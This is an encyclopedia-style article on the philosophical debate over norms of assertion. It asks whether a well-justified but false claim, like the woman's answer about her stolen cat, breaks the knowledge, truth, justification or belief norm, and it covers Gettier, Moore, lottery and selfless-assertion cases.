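# Whether a warranted but false assertion breaks the norms of assertion and honesty

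## What is the question about a false claim made for good reasons?

An assertion is a claim that something is so, as when someone tells a stranger the time, reports a traffic jam on a bridge or tells a doctor where it hurts. Asking, ordering and wishing are different acts, even when they concern the same fact, so "There is beer in the fridge" is an assertion but "Is there beer in the fridge?" is not. Since the 1990s philosophers have argued at length over what entitles a person to assert something, and they have had particular trouble with the speaker who has excellent reasons for a claim that is false.

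The entry on assertion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2007) gives this example. A friend asks a woman whether she keeps any pets, and she answers that she has a cat at home, as she has had for years. Unknown to her, thieves have broken into the house and taken everything, including the cat. Her answer is false, but any sensible person in her position would have given it.

Whether she did anything wrong depends partly on which standard applies. A norm of assertion states the condition a claim must meet to be permissible simply as an assertion, setting aside manners, prudence and morality. A true and well-supported remark can still be rude or betray a confidence, and a lie can save a life. The philosopher Timothy Williamson gave the idea its usual form in 1996: one must assert p only if p has C, where p is the claim and C is a property the theorist has to identify. Four proposals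 dominate the debate.

- The knowledge norm: assert something only if you know it.
- The truth norm: assert something only if it is true.
- The justification norm: assert something only if you have good enough reasons to believe it.
- The belief norm: assert something only if you believe it.

Each of these norms sets a minimum condition. A claim may meet that condition even though the speaker ought to keep it to herself, so saying that a norm "permits" a claim means only that the norm does not forbid it.

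Williamson also held that his rule, the knowledge norm, is constitutive of assertion, and he compared it to the rules of chess. Pushing pieces of wood around a board is chess only because certain rules apply to it. Similarly, he thought, an utterance is an assertion only because the knowledge norm applies to it. A rule can apply even when it is broken. Reinikainen, in *Constitutive Rules and Internal Criticism of Assertion*, gives the example of a liar, who asserts something they know is false.

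The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* includes Peter Pagin's objection to the comparison with chess: chess players rarely disagree about the rules and can consult a rule-book when they do, whereas philosophers of assertion cannot agree even about individual cases. Herman Cappelen went further and denied that the word "assertion" picks out any one kind of act. But a rule can bind an activity without defining it, so the question about the stolen cat remains even if the constitutive claim is wrong.

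### Knowledge, justification and Gettier cases

On the traditional analysis, a person knows something when it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the example of William, who flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but he did not know that it would. Philosophers disagree about what justification consists in. Some look only at the evidence in the person's own mind, and others at whether her way of forming beliefs usually yields true ones. The woman with the stolen cat does well by either standard.

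Philosophers call a state factive if one can be in it only when the thing in question is true. Knowledge is the usual example. Before the 2016 U.S. election, many people would have said they "knew" that Hillary Clinton would win. Most philosophers treat this as exaggeration, since she lost and nobody can know what is false. Allan Hazlett has argued from such examples that "knows" is not factive, but few philosophers agree. A norm is factive if nobody can comply with it while saying something false. The knowledge norm and the truth norm are factive in this sense, but the justification norm and the belief norm are not.

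That last point relies on the possibility of having good reasons to believe a falsehood. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, assumed this possibility and used it to overturn the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job and, unknown to him, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good reasons to believe it, but he does not know it, because it is true only by coincidence.

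In the stolen cat case, the woman's belief is justified but false. It is therefore not a Gettier case, which requires a justified *true* belief that falls short of knowledge. The two are easy to confuse because Smith also holds a justified false belief (that Jones will get the job), from which he infers his true one.

*The norm of assertion*, an experimental study by Kneer, uses a story to distinguish three cases. June is at a station when a friend asks her for the time over the phone, and she answers 5.30, reading it from the platform clock. If the clock works, she knows that it is 5.30. If the clock stopped weeks ago and the time happens to be 5.30 anyway, she is in a Gettier case. If the clock stopped weeks ago and the time is really 4.18, she has a justified false belief. Her answer satisfies the truth norm in the Gettier case but violates it when the time is 4.18.

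### Five cats

We can vary the cat example in the same ways, and in two more. In every variant, you tell your friend, "There is a cat in my house."

(a) Your cat is at home, as usual, and you know it.

(b) Thieves took your cat this morning, but a stray has climbed in through the window they broke. You know nothing of either event.

(c) Thieves took your cat this morning and the house is empty. Again you know nothing of it.

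(d) You know about the theft, believe the house is empty, and mean to deceive your friend, but a stray has climbed in.

(e) You own no cat. You have a hunch that one has got into the house, and you believe it, but none has.

| Case | Knowledge norm | Truth norm | Justification norm | Belief norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) known | permits | permits | permits | permits |
| (b) cat stolen, stray inside | forbids | permits | permits | permits |
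| (c) cat stolen, house empty | forbids | forbids | permits | permits |
| (d) attempted lie, stray inside | forbids | permits | forbids | forbids |
| (e) hunch, no cat | forbids | forbids | forbids | permits |

Case (b) is the Gettier case. Many authors call (c) an unlucky assertion and (d) a lucky one. The knowledge norm permits the fewest claims, because knowing something requires that it be true and that one believe it for good reasons; whatever this norm permits, the other three permit as well. Only the truth norm permits the would-be liar's claim in (d), and only the belief norm permits the hunch. Versions of the justification norm differ over whether the speaker must believe the claim or only have good reasons for it, but the column is the same on either version, because no one in the five cases has good reasons for a claim she does not believe.

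Factive norms forbid the assertion in case (c), while non-factive norms permit it. Of the cases, this one makes the factive norms look least plausible at first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even their defenders tend to concede that the answer about the stolen cat seems perfectly proper. They must therefore explain why a forbidden assertion seems so proper, and the usual explanation is that the speaker has an excuse.

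### Two senses of "warranted"

Claims like the one in (c) are often called warranted false assertions, a name that can mislead because "warranted" has more than one sense. Philosophers ordinarily call a claim warranted when it has strong justification, which a false claim can have. Alvin Plantinga uses the word differently. In his *Warrant: The Sober Truth*, "warrant" means whatever must be added to true belief, in sufficient quantity, to make it knowledge. His theory is that a belief has warrant when properly functioning mental faculties produce it, in surroundings that suit them, according to a design that successfully aims at truth.

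He added a condition about the immediate surroundings because of Gettier cases, one of which is close to case (b). A man parks his Chevrolet van in the football coach's space, and the coach's staff tow it away and destroy it. Meanwhile, he has won another Chevrolet van in a contest but has not yet heard that he won. When asked what he drives, he says "A Chevrolet van". His answer is honest and true, but it is not knowledge.

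A separate question is whether a belief can have warrant of Plantinga's kind and still be false. Merricks (1995), in *Warrant Entails Truth*, argued that it cannot, and his argument needs no theory of what warrant consists in. Suppose I have a warranted but false belief that Jones owns a Ford Escort. Now imagine a situation that differs only in that, seconds before I formed the belief, an aunt of Jones's died thousands of miles away and left him an Escort. My reasons are the same, so the belief still has warrant, but now it is also true. A true belief with warrant is knowledge by definition, yet this belief can't be knowledge because it is true only by accident, so the supposition leads to a contradiction.

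The cat cases lead to the same result. Cases (b) and (c) differ only by a stray cat you don't know about. If your belief in (c) had warrant in Plantinga's sense, your belief in (b) would have it too, and (b) would be a case of knowledge. Since (b) is not a case of knowledge, your belief in (c) lacks that kind of warrant, however good your reasons are.

Merricks allowed that an opponent could avoid the contradiction, but only by holding, among other things, that no false everyday belief, such as that it is noon or that a dog is nearby, can ever have warrant, while a mistaken belief about a sum sometimes can. Ryan (1996), in *Does Warrant Entail Truth?*, replied that Merricks had not established his conclusion, and Merricks (1997), in *More On Warrant's Entailing Truth*, answered with a revised version of his argument. Moon, in *Warrant does entail truth*, later defended the same conclusion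 with a new argument, while acknowledging that the earlier ones faced considerable unanswered objections.

That exchange concerns a technical term and does not undermine Gettier's assumption that one can have good reasons to believe a falsehood. Williamson uses "warranted" in another technical sense. As *Assertion and Its Many Norms* (2017) explains, he means an assertion that complies with the knowledge norm, so a speaker can have excellent evidence for an unwarranted assertion. On his use, and on Plantinga's if Merricks is right, "warranted false assertion" is a contradiction in terms.

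Here "warranted" has its ordinary sense, with a high threshold. A claim is warranted when the speaker's reasons are strong enough that she would know it to be true if it were true and no luck interfered. This is close to what Jonathan Kvanvig calls knowledge-level justification. The high threshold isolates the falsehood. If the speaker's reasons were weak, a critic could fault her for that, and the cat's absence would add little to the criticism. In case (c) her reasons are as good as in case (a), where she knows, so the only remaining complaint is that the cat is gone.

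### From Moore to Williamson

The idea that assertion is connected to knowledge is older than Williamson's rule. In 1942 G. E. Moore noted that it sounds absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", although both halves could be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* quotes his explanation that in asserting something "you imply, though you don't assert, that you know" it. Max Black took up the idea in 1952. After Gettier's 1963 paper, a speaker who implied that she knew something was implying more than that she was right and had good reasons. Peter Unger added evidence from conversation in 1975. He noted that people routinely respond to an assertion with "How do you know?" and that the speaker cannot avoid answering by protesting that she never said she knew.

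These writers were describing what a speaker conveys about herself. Williamson, in 1996 and again in a 2000 book, turned the description into a rule, which changes the charge against the woman in the stolen cat example. On the older view, she has represented herself as knowing something she does not know. On Williamson's view, she has made an assertion she lacked the authority to make, which he compares to giving an order without the authority to give it. The second charge is much more serious, and most of the resistance to the knowledge norm comes from people who do not think she deserves it.

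### Rule, blame and honesty

Part of that resistance may come from treating several questions about case (c) as one. One of these questions is whether the speaker broke a rule of assertion. As the table shows, she did if the norm is factive, but not if it requires only good reasons or belief.

Another question is whether anyone may blame her. McKinnon (2012), in *Reasonable Assertions*, described a widespread conviction in this literature that asserting something false merits criticism. But criticizing a claim is different from blaming the person who made it. A philosopher who thinks the woman broke a rule can consistently hold that she is blameless, because she had no way of knowing about the thieves.

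A separate question is whether she was dishonest. In a passage that Kneer and Marsili quote in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, Augustine wrote that a person who says what he believes does not lie, even if what he says is false. He added that such a person may still be at fault in another way, for instance by believing what he ought not to believe. The woman with the stolen cat said what she believed and had not been careless in believing it.

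The would-be liar in case (d) is her opposite. He says something true, so he doesn't break the truth norm, but he meant to deceive his friend and failed only because a stray had climbed through the window.

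## Why do many philosophers hold that one may assert only what one knows?

Williamson's knowledge norm forbids every false assertion, including the honest answer about the stolen cat, because nobody can know what is false. Few people would arrive at this norm by considering such cases. Its defenders mostly argue from facts about how people talk, which they say the norm explains better than any rival does. Benton sets out this case at length in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* and calls it overwhelming.

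Defenders of the norm disagree about whether knowledge is always enough to permit assertion. Lauffer (2024), in *A Defense of Knowledge Norm Parity*, thinks it is not. Suppose a doctor hears from her assistant that a patient has pancreatic cancer but has not looked at the charts. On Lauffer's view, she knows the diagnosis, but not in a way that entitles her to announce it to the patient. The disagreement does not matter for false assertions, because no one can know something false.

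### "It is raining, but I don't know that it is"

Moore's absurd remark about dogs has many variants, and most of the discussion uses one about rain: "It is raining, but I don't know that it is." Benton points out that the same words make sense after "if", as when a person says that if it is raining and she doesn't know it, she will get soaked. The absurdity therefore comes from asserting the words outright.

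The knowledge norm explains this because the sentence can be true but nobody can know it. Smith (2022) gives the proof in *Two accounts of assertion*. Suppose that a speaker does know it.

1. She knows that it is raining and that she does not know that it is raining.
2. Anyone who knows a conjunction knows both halves, so she knows that it is raining.
3. For the same reason, she knows that she does not know that it is raining.
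4. Whatever a person knows is true, so it follows from step 3 that she does not know that it is raining.
5. Step 4 contradicts step 2, so she cannot know the whole sentence after all.

If one may assert only what one knows, nobody may ever assert "It is raining, but I don't know that it is". The same holds for "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", since knowing something involves believing it.

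The truth norm explains the absurdity less well, because the sentence is sometimes true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Weiner, who defends that norm, has to explain the absurdity by general principles of cooperative conversation instead.

The justification norm also seems to be in difficulty. If we replace "knows" with "justifiably believes", the proof fails at step 4, because a person can justifiably believe that she lacks knowledge when in fact she has it. Smith, who prefers a norm of justified belief, answers this problem with the idea of a defeater, which is information that takes away one's justification for a belief. Suppose he sees a couch that looks red and believes that it is red. If he learns that a red light is shining on it, he should give up the belief. Now suppose he learns only that he does not know that the couch is red. The explanation must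 be strange lighting, a hallucination, colour blindness or something similar, and learning of any of these would oblige him to give up the belief. So he should give it up even without learning which it is. If that is right, nobody can justifiably believe both that p and that she does not know that p, and the justification norm forbids Moore's sentence too.

This is a good reply, but it depends on a disputed principle. Benton reports that most philosophers find it quite plausible that a person could be justified in believing both that it is raining and that she does not know it. A lottery is the obvious place to look for an example.

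### A million tickets

Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and one winner. Your friend holds a ticket, and the draw has taken place, but neither of you has heard the result. "Your ticket has lost" is 99.9999 per cent likely to be true, yet many philosophers think you should not say it. Smith observes that your friend would naturally assume you had inside information, and might wish you had kept quiet once he found out that you had only considered the odds. DeRose (1996), in *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries*, noticed that with a lottery of 20 million tickets one can say "It's probably a loser", or even that it is quite certain to be a loser, but one cannot flatly assert that it is a loser.

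Flatly asserting that a given lottery ticket has lost seems improper however many tickets there are. This counts against the proposal that we may assert anything whose probability exceeds a threshold t, where t is less than 1, because in a lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets, the probability that a given ticket has lost is greater than t. If t is 99.9999 per cent, two million tickets are enough to refute the proposal. A threshold of 1 would forbid nearly everything people say. Cats live for about fifteen years, so roughly one in five thousand dies on any given day. An owner who has been out since breakfast may still say that she has a healthy-looking cat at home, even though she is more likely to be wrong than someone who says that the lottery ticket has lost.

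The knowledge norm explains the difference if, as many philosophers think, the owner can know about her cat but nobody can know from the odds alone that a ticket has lost. The fault in the lottery claim can't be falsehood, since the same claim would be true of 999,999 of the million tickets.

Not everyone finds it improper to assert that a lottery ticket will lose. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) imagine that Miriam, who holds one of 2,000 tickets, says she has entered the lottery instead of saving for retirement. Her friend Lucy tells her that she is not going to win, which seems reasonable. Benton himself gives lottery cases little weight, because even some defenders of the knowledge norm do not find such claims improper.

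For those who do, Smith has another explanation, which is that the odds alone do not justify outright belief that the ticket has lost. He argues that nobody can aim at justified belief without also aiming at knowledge, because when a justified belief falls short of knowledge, something has gone wrong that the believer is unaware of. Suppose a walker takes a disguised dog for a sheep while a real sheep grazes out of sight behind a hill. He has a justified true belief that there is a sheep in the meadow, but he could not have set out to have such a belief without knowledge. If he had disguised the dog and hidden the sheep himself, he would know that there was a sheep. The lottery involves no such hidden mishap. Someone who believed on the odds alone that a ticket had lost would knowingly be settling for less than knowledge, so Smith concludes that her belief would not be justified.

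Igor Douven reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. If you could justifiably believe of each ticket that it had lost, and could combine your justified beliefs, you could justifiably believe that every ticket had lost, which you know to be false.

Lottery cases are therefore a problem for any norm that requires only high probability. They support a knowledge norm over a justification norm only if high probability is enough to justify a belief, and there are independent reasons to doubt that.

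### Questions and challenges

It is natural to answer "Is the meeting at three?" with "I don't know," even though the question is about the meeting and the answer is about oneself. People also use "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" almost interchangeably. Both habits make sense if one may assert only what one knows. The questioner wants an assertion, and someone who answers "I don't know" is explaining why she is in no position to make one.

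John Turri (2011), in *The Express Knowledge Account*, pointed to the phrase "I can tell you that ...", as in "I can tell you that your paper is still out with the referee". It would be very odd to say this right after admitting that one did not know where the paper was. On the knowledge norm, the speaker would be admitting to lacking the very permission they then claim with "I can".

Philosophers also cite the ways people challenge assertions. Unger pointed to the question "How do you know?", and Williamson added two ruder challenges: "Do you know that?", which openly questions the speaker's authority, and "You don't know that!", which rejects it. Benton connects these challenges with Moore's sentences. If a man says it is raining, a friend asks how he knows, and he replies that he doesn't but that it is raining all the same, he has said one of Moore's sentences over the course of a conversation,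 and it sounds no better than when said all at once.

English usage also offers some support. In "Amia went home early, I think", the words "I think" weaken the claim, but "Amia went home early, I know" sounds redundant. Benton (2011), in *Two More for the Knowledge Account of Assertion*, argued that it sounds redundant because the plain sentence already presents the speaker as knowing. The same idea explains why "Perhaps Amia went home early; indeed, I know she did" sounds odd, since a person who knows has no need of "perhaps".

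Jonathan Adler's argument, which Benton thinks others have overlooked, concerns a murder inquiry. One detective asserts that either Miss Scarlett did it or the weapon was a wrench (or both). Another replies that the wrench is too heavy for Miss Scarlett to have wielded. This rules out one way the first claim could be true. Suppose the first claim was 90 per cent likely, and 50 of those 90 points came from the possibility that she used a wrench. Ruling that out lowers the likelihood to 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. Yet nobody takes the reply as an objection, and both detectives treat the first claim as settled and reason from it. This is a problem for a norm of high probability, but less obviously for a norm of justified belief, since people who believe something outright reason from it in the same way.

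The most common reply to the argument from challenges is that "How do you know?" is only a request for reasons. Graham (2023) supports this reply in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, arguing that once a speaker has given excellent reasons, nobody grants that they are excellent and then asks again how she knows.

But that does not explain the challenge "You don't know that!" Smith argues that a challenger who wants to dislodge an assertion has to supply a defeater, and that most defeaters work only against particular grounds. "There's a red light on that couch" works against someone who says the couch is red because it looks red, but not against someone who read it in a catalogue. "That's not true" and "You don't know that" both work whatever the speaker's grounds are, but the first commits the challenger to the opposite claim and the second to much less. Williamson had thought that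 if something short of knowledge were enough for assertion, a speaker could admit that she did not know and still stand by what she had said. On Smith's account she can't, because the admission would destroy her justification.

### Representing oneself as knowing

Even if all these replies fail and people who assert something do represent themselves as knowing it, it is a further question whether they are required to know it. Williamson linked the two through his comparison of assertions with orders. Someone who performs an act that requires authority generally represents herself as having that authority, so if assertion requires knowledge, someone who asserts something represents herself as knowing it.

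Graham, replying to Benton, points out that this reasoning runs from the norm to the representation. To argue from the representation to the norm, Benton would have to show that nothing else explains the representation as well. Graham offers an alternative from the philosopher Peter van Elswyk, who has proposed that a plain English sentence contains a silent "I know". On this view, "Whales are mammals" has the structure of "Whales are mammals, I know", with the last two words unpronounced. Whether the sentence is true still depends only on whales. The silent words indicate how the listener should take it, as a spoken "I think" would. Moore's sentences then sound contradictory because the speaker claims knowledge silently and denies it aloud, and a spoken "I know" sounds redundant because it repeats the silent one. Some of van Elswyk's evidence comes from languages whose grammar requires speakers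 to mark how they know what they are saying.

Graham does not defend this theory. His argument requires only that a fact about grammar could explain the linguistic evidence without a rule of conduct. Benton correctly notes that one could accept both the silent words and the norm. But if the silent words already explain the evidence, that evidence gives us much less reason to add the norm.

The woman whose cat had been stolen wouldn't be shown to have done wrong either, even if her assertion carried an unspoken "I know". She would have conveyed two falsehoods, that she had a cat at home and that she knew it, but she had excellent reasons to believe both. Philosophers disagree about whether a person may convey a falsehood that she has excellent reasons to believe.

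### Certainty and being sure

"Are you sure?" is as ordinary a reply to an assertion as "Do you know that?", and "It is raining, but I'm not certain that it is" sounds about as bad as Moore's sentence. If the corresponding facts about knowledge support a knowledge norm, these facts seem to support a certainty norm, like the one Jason Stanley proposed in 2008.

Mandelkern and Dorst think this line of argument proves far too much. It also sounds wrong to say "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost", or to tell a shopper that the butternut squash is in aisle 4 but that you can't rule out every possibility that it isn't. Yet nobody believes that a grocery clerk must be willing to bet his life on where the squash is before telling a shopper. Something other than a norm of assertion must make these sentences odd, and it might well explain why adding "but I don't know" sounds odd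 too.

Defenders of the certainty norm reply that the standards for certainty vary with context, so the clerk counts as certain until someone raises the standards by asking whether the clerk is certain. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that if the word "certain" could raise the standards so easily, it should be able to do so mid-sentence, and then "It's in aisle 4, but I'm not absolutely certain" would be fine.

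A milder proposal is that one should assert only what one is sure of, in the everyday sense in which people are sure of their own names. Goodman and Holguín (2022), in *Thinking and being sure*, stress that this does not require the absolute certainty that Descartes sought. Defenders of the knowledge norm can agree that speakers should be sure of what they assert, because they hold that knowing something involves being sure of it. Goodman and Holguín instead treat this requirement as basic and add a second norm, that one should be sure only of what one knows. Anyone who asserts something she does not know therefore breaks one of the two norms.

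Goodman and Holguín support this with the case of Jones, who once read that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 and has forgotten reading it. Asked for the date, he says that he isn't sure but thinks it was 1066. They hold that Jones still remembers the date and therefore knows it, but that he should not flatly assert it. If so, the knowledge norm doesn't explain what would be wrong with flatly asserting it.

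*Asserting, Knowing and Being Sure* (2025) defends the older view. Its main objection is that norms do not combine in this way. Someone who has signed up for a marathon should exercise every day, and someone who exercises every day should eat heartily, but it does not follow that a runner who has signed up and stayed on the sofa should eat heartily. A man who is sure of something he does not know has already broken the norm for being sure, but the proposed norm of assertion requires only that he be sure, so it permits him to speak. The paper also argues that Jones either remembers the date too faintly to know it, or knows it and is surer than he admits. Even if he knows the date without realising it, a flat assertion would be reckless, because he would be complying with the norm only by luck.

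The paper concedes that its position has problems. Not everyone accepts that knowing something involves being sure of it. Also, a norm that requires something may not require everything involved in doing it. For example, one has to breathe in order to help a friend, but a promise to help creates no duty to breathe.

The stolen cat shows why this dispute matters. The woman is sure that her cat is at home. If the basic norm of assertion is to be sure of what one asserts, and the 2025 objection is sound, she complied with that norm. At most, she was at fault in her belief, because she was sure of something she did not know. *Asserting, Knowing and Being Sure* criticises the surety norm for not forbidding false assertions, but people who see nothing wrong with her answer will count this in the norm's favour.

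### Is assertion weak?

Mandelkern and Dorst pose the more radical challenge. They hold that one can properly assert things that one does not know, is not sure of, and even thinks more likely false than true. Suppose John is bringing takeaway to dinner, and Liam thinks there is a 55 per cent chance it will be Indian, with the rest split among Chinese, Thai and Italian. When asked what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian." In another case, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and no one else has more than one. When asked who will win, a colleague says that Claire will. She has a one in four chance, but she is far more likely to win than anyone else.

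Another case is a quiz contestant who says that she does not know when the Seven Years' War began, except that it was in the 1700s. The host insists on a guess, and she says, "The war started in 1760." (It started in 1756.) Mandelkern and Dorst think that her answer is entirely proper, although everyone present knows that she does not know. It would be absurd to ask her how she knows. Yet it would still sound wrong for her to say, "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." Since they think she may assert each half separately, they conclude that a knowledge norm cannot explain why the combination sounds wrong.

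They suggest instead that speakers must act as if they were absolutely certain while making an assertion, but may drop the pretence immediately afterwards. They admit that they do not know why such a norm would exist. In their view, a speaker actually needs only belief, which is itself a low standard because it is a best guess that trades accuracy against informativeness. "John will bring something" is more likely to be true than "He'll bring Indian", but it doesn't help anyone choose a wine to go with the food.

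Van Elswyk and Benton replied in defence of strong assertion. They do not find the quiz answer quite proper, and report that the people they consulted preferred "My guess is that the war started in 1760". They compare the host to a teacher who encourages a class to offer half-formed ideas. The teacher has lowered the standard and so cannot then demand to know how the pupils know. They also object that a norm of pretending to be certain does nothing to keep assertions reliable, so another norm must do that, and they think it will require knowledge.

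If a guess is an assertion, the knowledge norm is false, at least as a norm for every assertion. One could reply that guessing is a separate act with a lower standard, but Mandelkern and Dorst reasonably ask how to tell guesses from assertions without assuming the knowledge norm. This dispute is not about whether assertions must be true, since Mandelkern and Dorst also count a norm of strongly justified belief as a strong norm, and that norm permits the woman's answer about her cat.

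### The evidence and the stolen cat

Most of the evidence for the knowledge norm concerns people who can tell that they lack knowledge. The person who utters Moore's sentence says so herself, the lottery player is aware that he has only the odds, and anyone who answers "I don't know" has realized that she doesn't. Each of them should keep quiet or hedge. The woman with the stolen cat has no reason to do either, and if her friend asks how she knows, she can give a good answer. The first three cases show that a speaker needs strong reasons and may not assert something while admitting that she doesn't know it, but they don't show that she needs to be right. Benton can reply that a single norm covers all the evidence, whereas its rivals need to be supplemented. That is a real advantage over the truth norm, but a smaller one over Smith's view, on which defeat explains both Moore's sentences and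 the challenge "How do you know?"

One piece of conversational evidence does concern speakers who are unaware of their mistake, and Smith uses it against the knowledge norm. In his example, he tells his friend Bruce that the couch is red, and Bruce points out the red light. Smith accepts that he might be wrong about the colour. But when Bruce insists that he should never have called the couch red, Smith protests that he couldn't have known about the light. If the knowledge norm is correct, Bruce is right, because Smith didn't know that the couch was red. His belief was justified but false if the couch is white, and he was in a Gettier case if it is red.

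A defender of the norm can say that Smith broke it but has an excuse. Smith answers that he would not concede having done anything that needed an excuse. His protest is only one philosopher's report of what he would say, and Benton's explanation for such protests is that people often deny that someone broke a rule when they mean he was not to blame.

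## Can good reasons be enough without truth?

Other philosophers agree with Smith that a person fooled by a hidden red light has done nothing that needs excusing. They think a speaker with good enough reasons may assert something even if it turns out to be false, so on their view the woman with the stolen cat broke no rule of assertion. They disagree about how good the reasons must be, whether the speaker must also believe what she says, and whether the standard is the same in every conversation.

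An older source for this approach is the philosopher of language H. Paul Grice, who proposed maxims that people expect one another to follow in cooperative conversation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his maxims of Quality. The main one is "Try to make your contribution one that is true." Under it are two narrower maxims, "Do not say that which you believe to be false" and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." The main maxim requires only that speakers try to say something true. The woman followed all three, because she was trying to tell the truth, did not believe that her answer was false, and had plenty of evidence for it.

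The word "adequate" leaves it open how much evidence a speaker needs, and later philosophers have answered that in different ways.

### How good must the reasons be?

Igor Douven proposed in 2006 that people should assert only what is rationally credible, meaning what it would be rational for them to believe. He derived this rule from a principle so basic that he called it the zeroth law of rationality. Simion sets out Douven's reasoning in *Assertion, Knowledge and Rational Credibility*.

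1. Do something only if it is rational for you to do it.
2. So assert something only if it is rational for you to assert it.
3. Believing something is asserting it to oneself.
4. If it is rational to assert something, it is rational to assert it to oneself.
5. So assert something only if it is rational for you to believe it.

Douven thinks we are committed to the first step anyway. He argues that if his norm explains the linguistic evidence as well as the knowledge norm does, we should prefer his because it is simpler.

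Douven takes "rational" in step 5 to mean that the speaker has knowledge-level justification, but Simion points out that nothing in the argument establishes this. Williamson holds that it is rational to believe something only if one knows it, and if he is right, step 5 leads to the knowledge norm instead. So the argument does not favour Douven's norm over the knowledge norm. But Williamson's view has a drawback, because it makes the woman's belief about her cat irrational, although anyone with her evidence would have believed the same.

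Christoph Kelp raised a different problem. Douven accepts that our goal as believers is to have many true beliefs and few false ones. Suppose someone offers Kelp a million true beliefs if he asserts that two plus two equals five. Given that goal, it would be highly rational for him to assert this, even though he has no justification for believing it. Simion sets this objection aside because Douven could avoid it by judging general policies, rather than individual acts, by their results.

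Lackey (2007) defended a similar norm in *Norms of Assertion*, on which it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she asserts. The speaker must also assert it at least partly because it is reasonable to believe, which excludes someone who has good evidence but ignores it. Neither Douven nor Lackey requires the speaker to believe what she asserts, but Jonathan Kvanvig does. He also requires justification strong enough for knowledge, so that only falsehood or bad luck could keep the speaker from knowing. The woman with the stolen cat meets all three of these standards.

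Mikkel Gerken holds that a speaker must be able to state reasons for her claim, and that the reasons must be good enough for the conversation she is in. The woman could easily do this by explaining that she has had the cat for years. Jones, who remembers the date of the Battle of Hastings but not where he read it, could offer much less. Gerken's norm therefore permits some claims that the speaker does not know, but it may also forbid some that she does, so it is not simply a weaker version of the knowledge norm.

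McKinnon includes practical circumstances in the norm itself. The speaker needs reasons adequate to the context, and the social conventions and practical conditions must also be right. On this view, if missing a train would be a disaster and running for the wrong one would do little harm, a person may shout "That's your train. Run!" while still doubting that it is. According to *Assertion and Its Many Norms*, Williamson thought that almost the same shout breaks the knowledge norm but that the urgency overrides the norm.

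McKinnon even permits some assertions that the speaker knows to be false. A physics teacher may describe the atom to young pupils using Niels Bohr's outdated model, because the pupils could justifiably believe it. This goes well beyond the case of the stolen cat, in which the woman believed what she said.

Sanford Goldberg thinks that what a speaker needs in order to assert something depends partly on what everyone present can reasonably take for granted about their interests, the information they need and how good the available information is likely to be. In a philosophy seminar, for example, people assert theories that nobody could claim to know. In other settings he thinks a speaker does need knowledge, and he suggests that this may be the default. His view therefore leaves it unclear whether the woman broke the norm. She did if an ordinary question about pets calls for knowledge, but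 not if her friend could reasonably expect only good reasons.

### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

Lackey's best-known case concerns Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade. She has believed in creationism since childhood as part of her faith. But she recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution, and she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports. So she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't believe it. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion, meaning that the speaker has excellent evidence and appreciates its strength but, for reasons unrelated to the evidence, doesn't believe what she says.

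Stella seems to have done nothing wrong. But a person cannot know what she does not believe, so the knowledge norm forbids her statement. Lackey concludes that the norm is false.

The example also counts against Kvanvig's norm and Grice's maxim about not saying what one believes to be false. It does not count against the truth norm, because what Stella tells her pupils is true. If Lackey is right, a speaker can sometimes properly assert something she doesn't believe. The woman with the stolen cat believes what she says, but it is false, so her assertion needs a separate defence.

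In *Selfless Assertions*, Turri replied that people naturally take Stella to know what she is teaching. He gave 150 U.S. residents a version of her story without Lackey's statement that she neither believes nor knows that modern humans evolved. He asked one group whether Stella believes it "at least on some level", and the others whether she knows it or recognises it. Overall, 81 per cent agreed at least somewhat, and 87 per cent agreed that she should tell the pupils.

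Turri found much the same with another of Lackey's characters, a paediatrician. After his daughter is diagnosed with autism, he loses his conviction that vaccines are unconnected to it, but he still tells a baby's parents that there is no connection. Of 99 participants, 89 per cent credited him with belief or knowledge. When Turri dropped the words "at least on some level" and asked 51 other people, 73 per cent did.

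These results suggest that Lackey's cases are less clear than they first seemed, but they don't refute her argument. She needs only one possible speaker who asserts something on excellent evidence without believing it, and she stipulated that Stella was such a person. The participants' view that Stella "should" speak is also hard to interpret. In the same study, 82 per cent thought it would be morally bad not to tell schoolchildren that humans evolved, and the more strongly people thought so, the more they agreed that Stella should say it. Kvanvig, in *Norms of Assertion* (a chapter that shares its title with Lackey's article), notes that all sides in the debate accept that a speaker may break a norm of assertion when someone's life is at stake. So neither Lackey's intuition nor Turri's data establishes that Stella complied with the norm, since both may reflect a judgment that she did the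 right thing overall.

Some defenders of the knowledge norm accept that Stella lacks the belief. One reply is that the norm can allow for a speaker who accepts a claim, or is committed to it, without believing it. Another is that her sentence is a "presentation", a related speech act that involves a different commitment from assertion. But Stella's pupils would surely think that she was telling them where humans came from. If she was only presenting a claim, it is hard to see how they could tell her lesson apart from one by a teacher who believes in evolution.

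The Stella case also raises a problem for Lackey's own norm. McGlynn (2008) points out that, in cases like this, it is reasonable for the speaker to believe a claim and also to believe that she does not know it. Lackey's norm therefore seems to permit Stella to say "Humans evolved, but I don't know that they did", which sounds as bad as Moore's sentence about the rain. Lackey responds with a second norm, which forbids an assertion if it is reasonable for the speaker to think it will mislead people in the context. She suggests this norm might follow from Grice's maxims, and McGlynn thinks her position would be stronger if it did.

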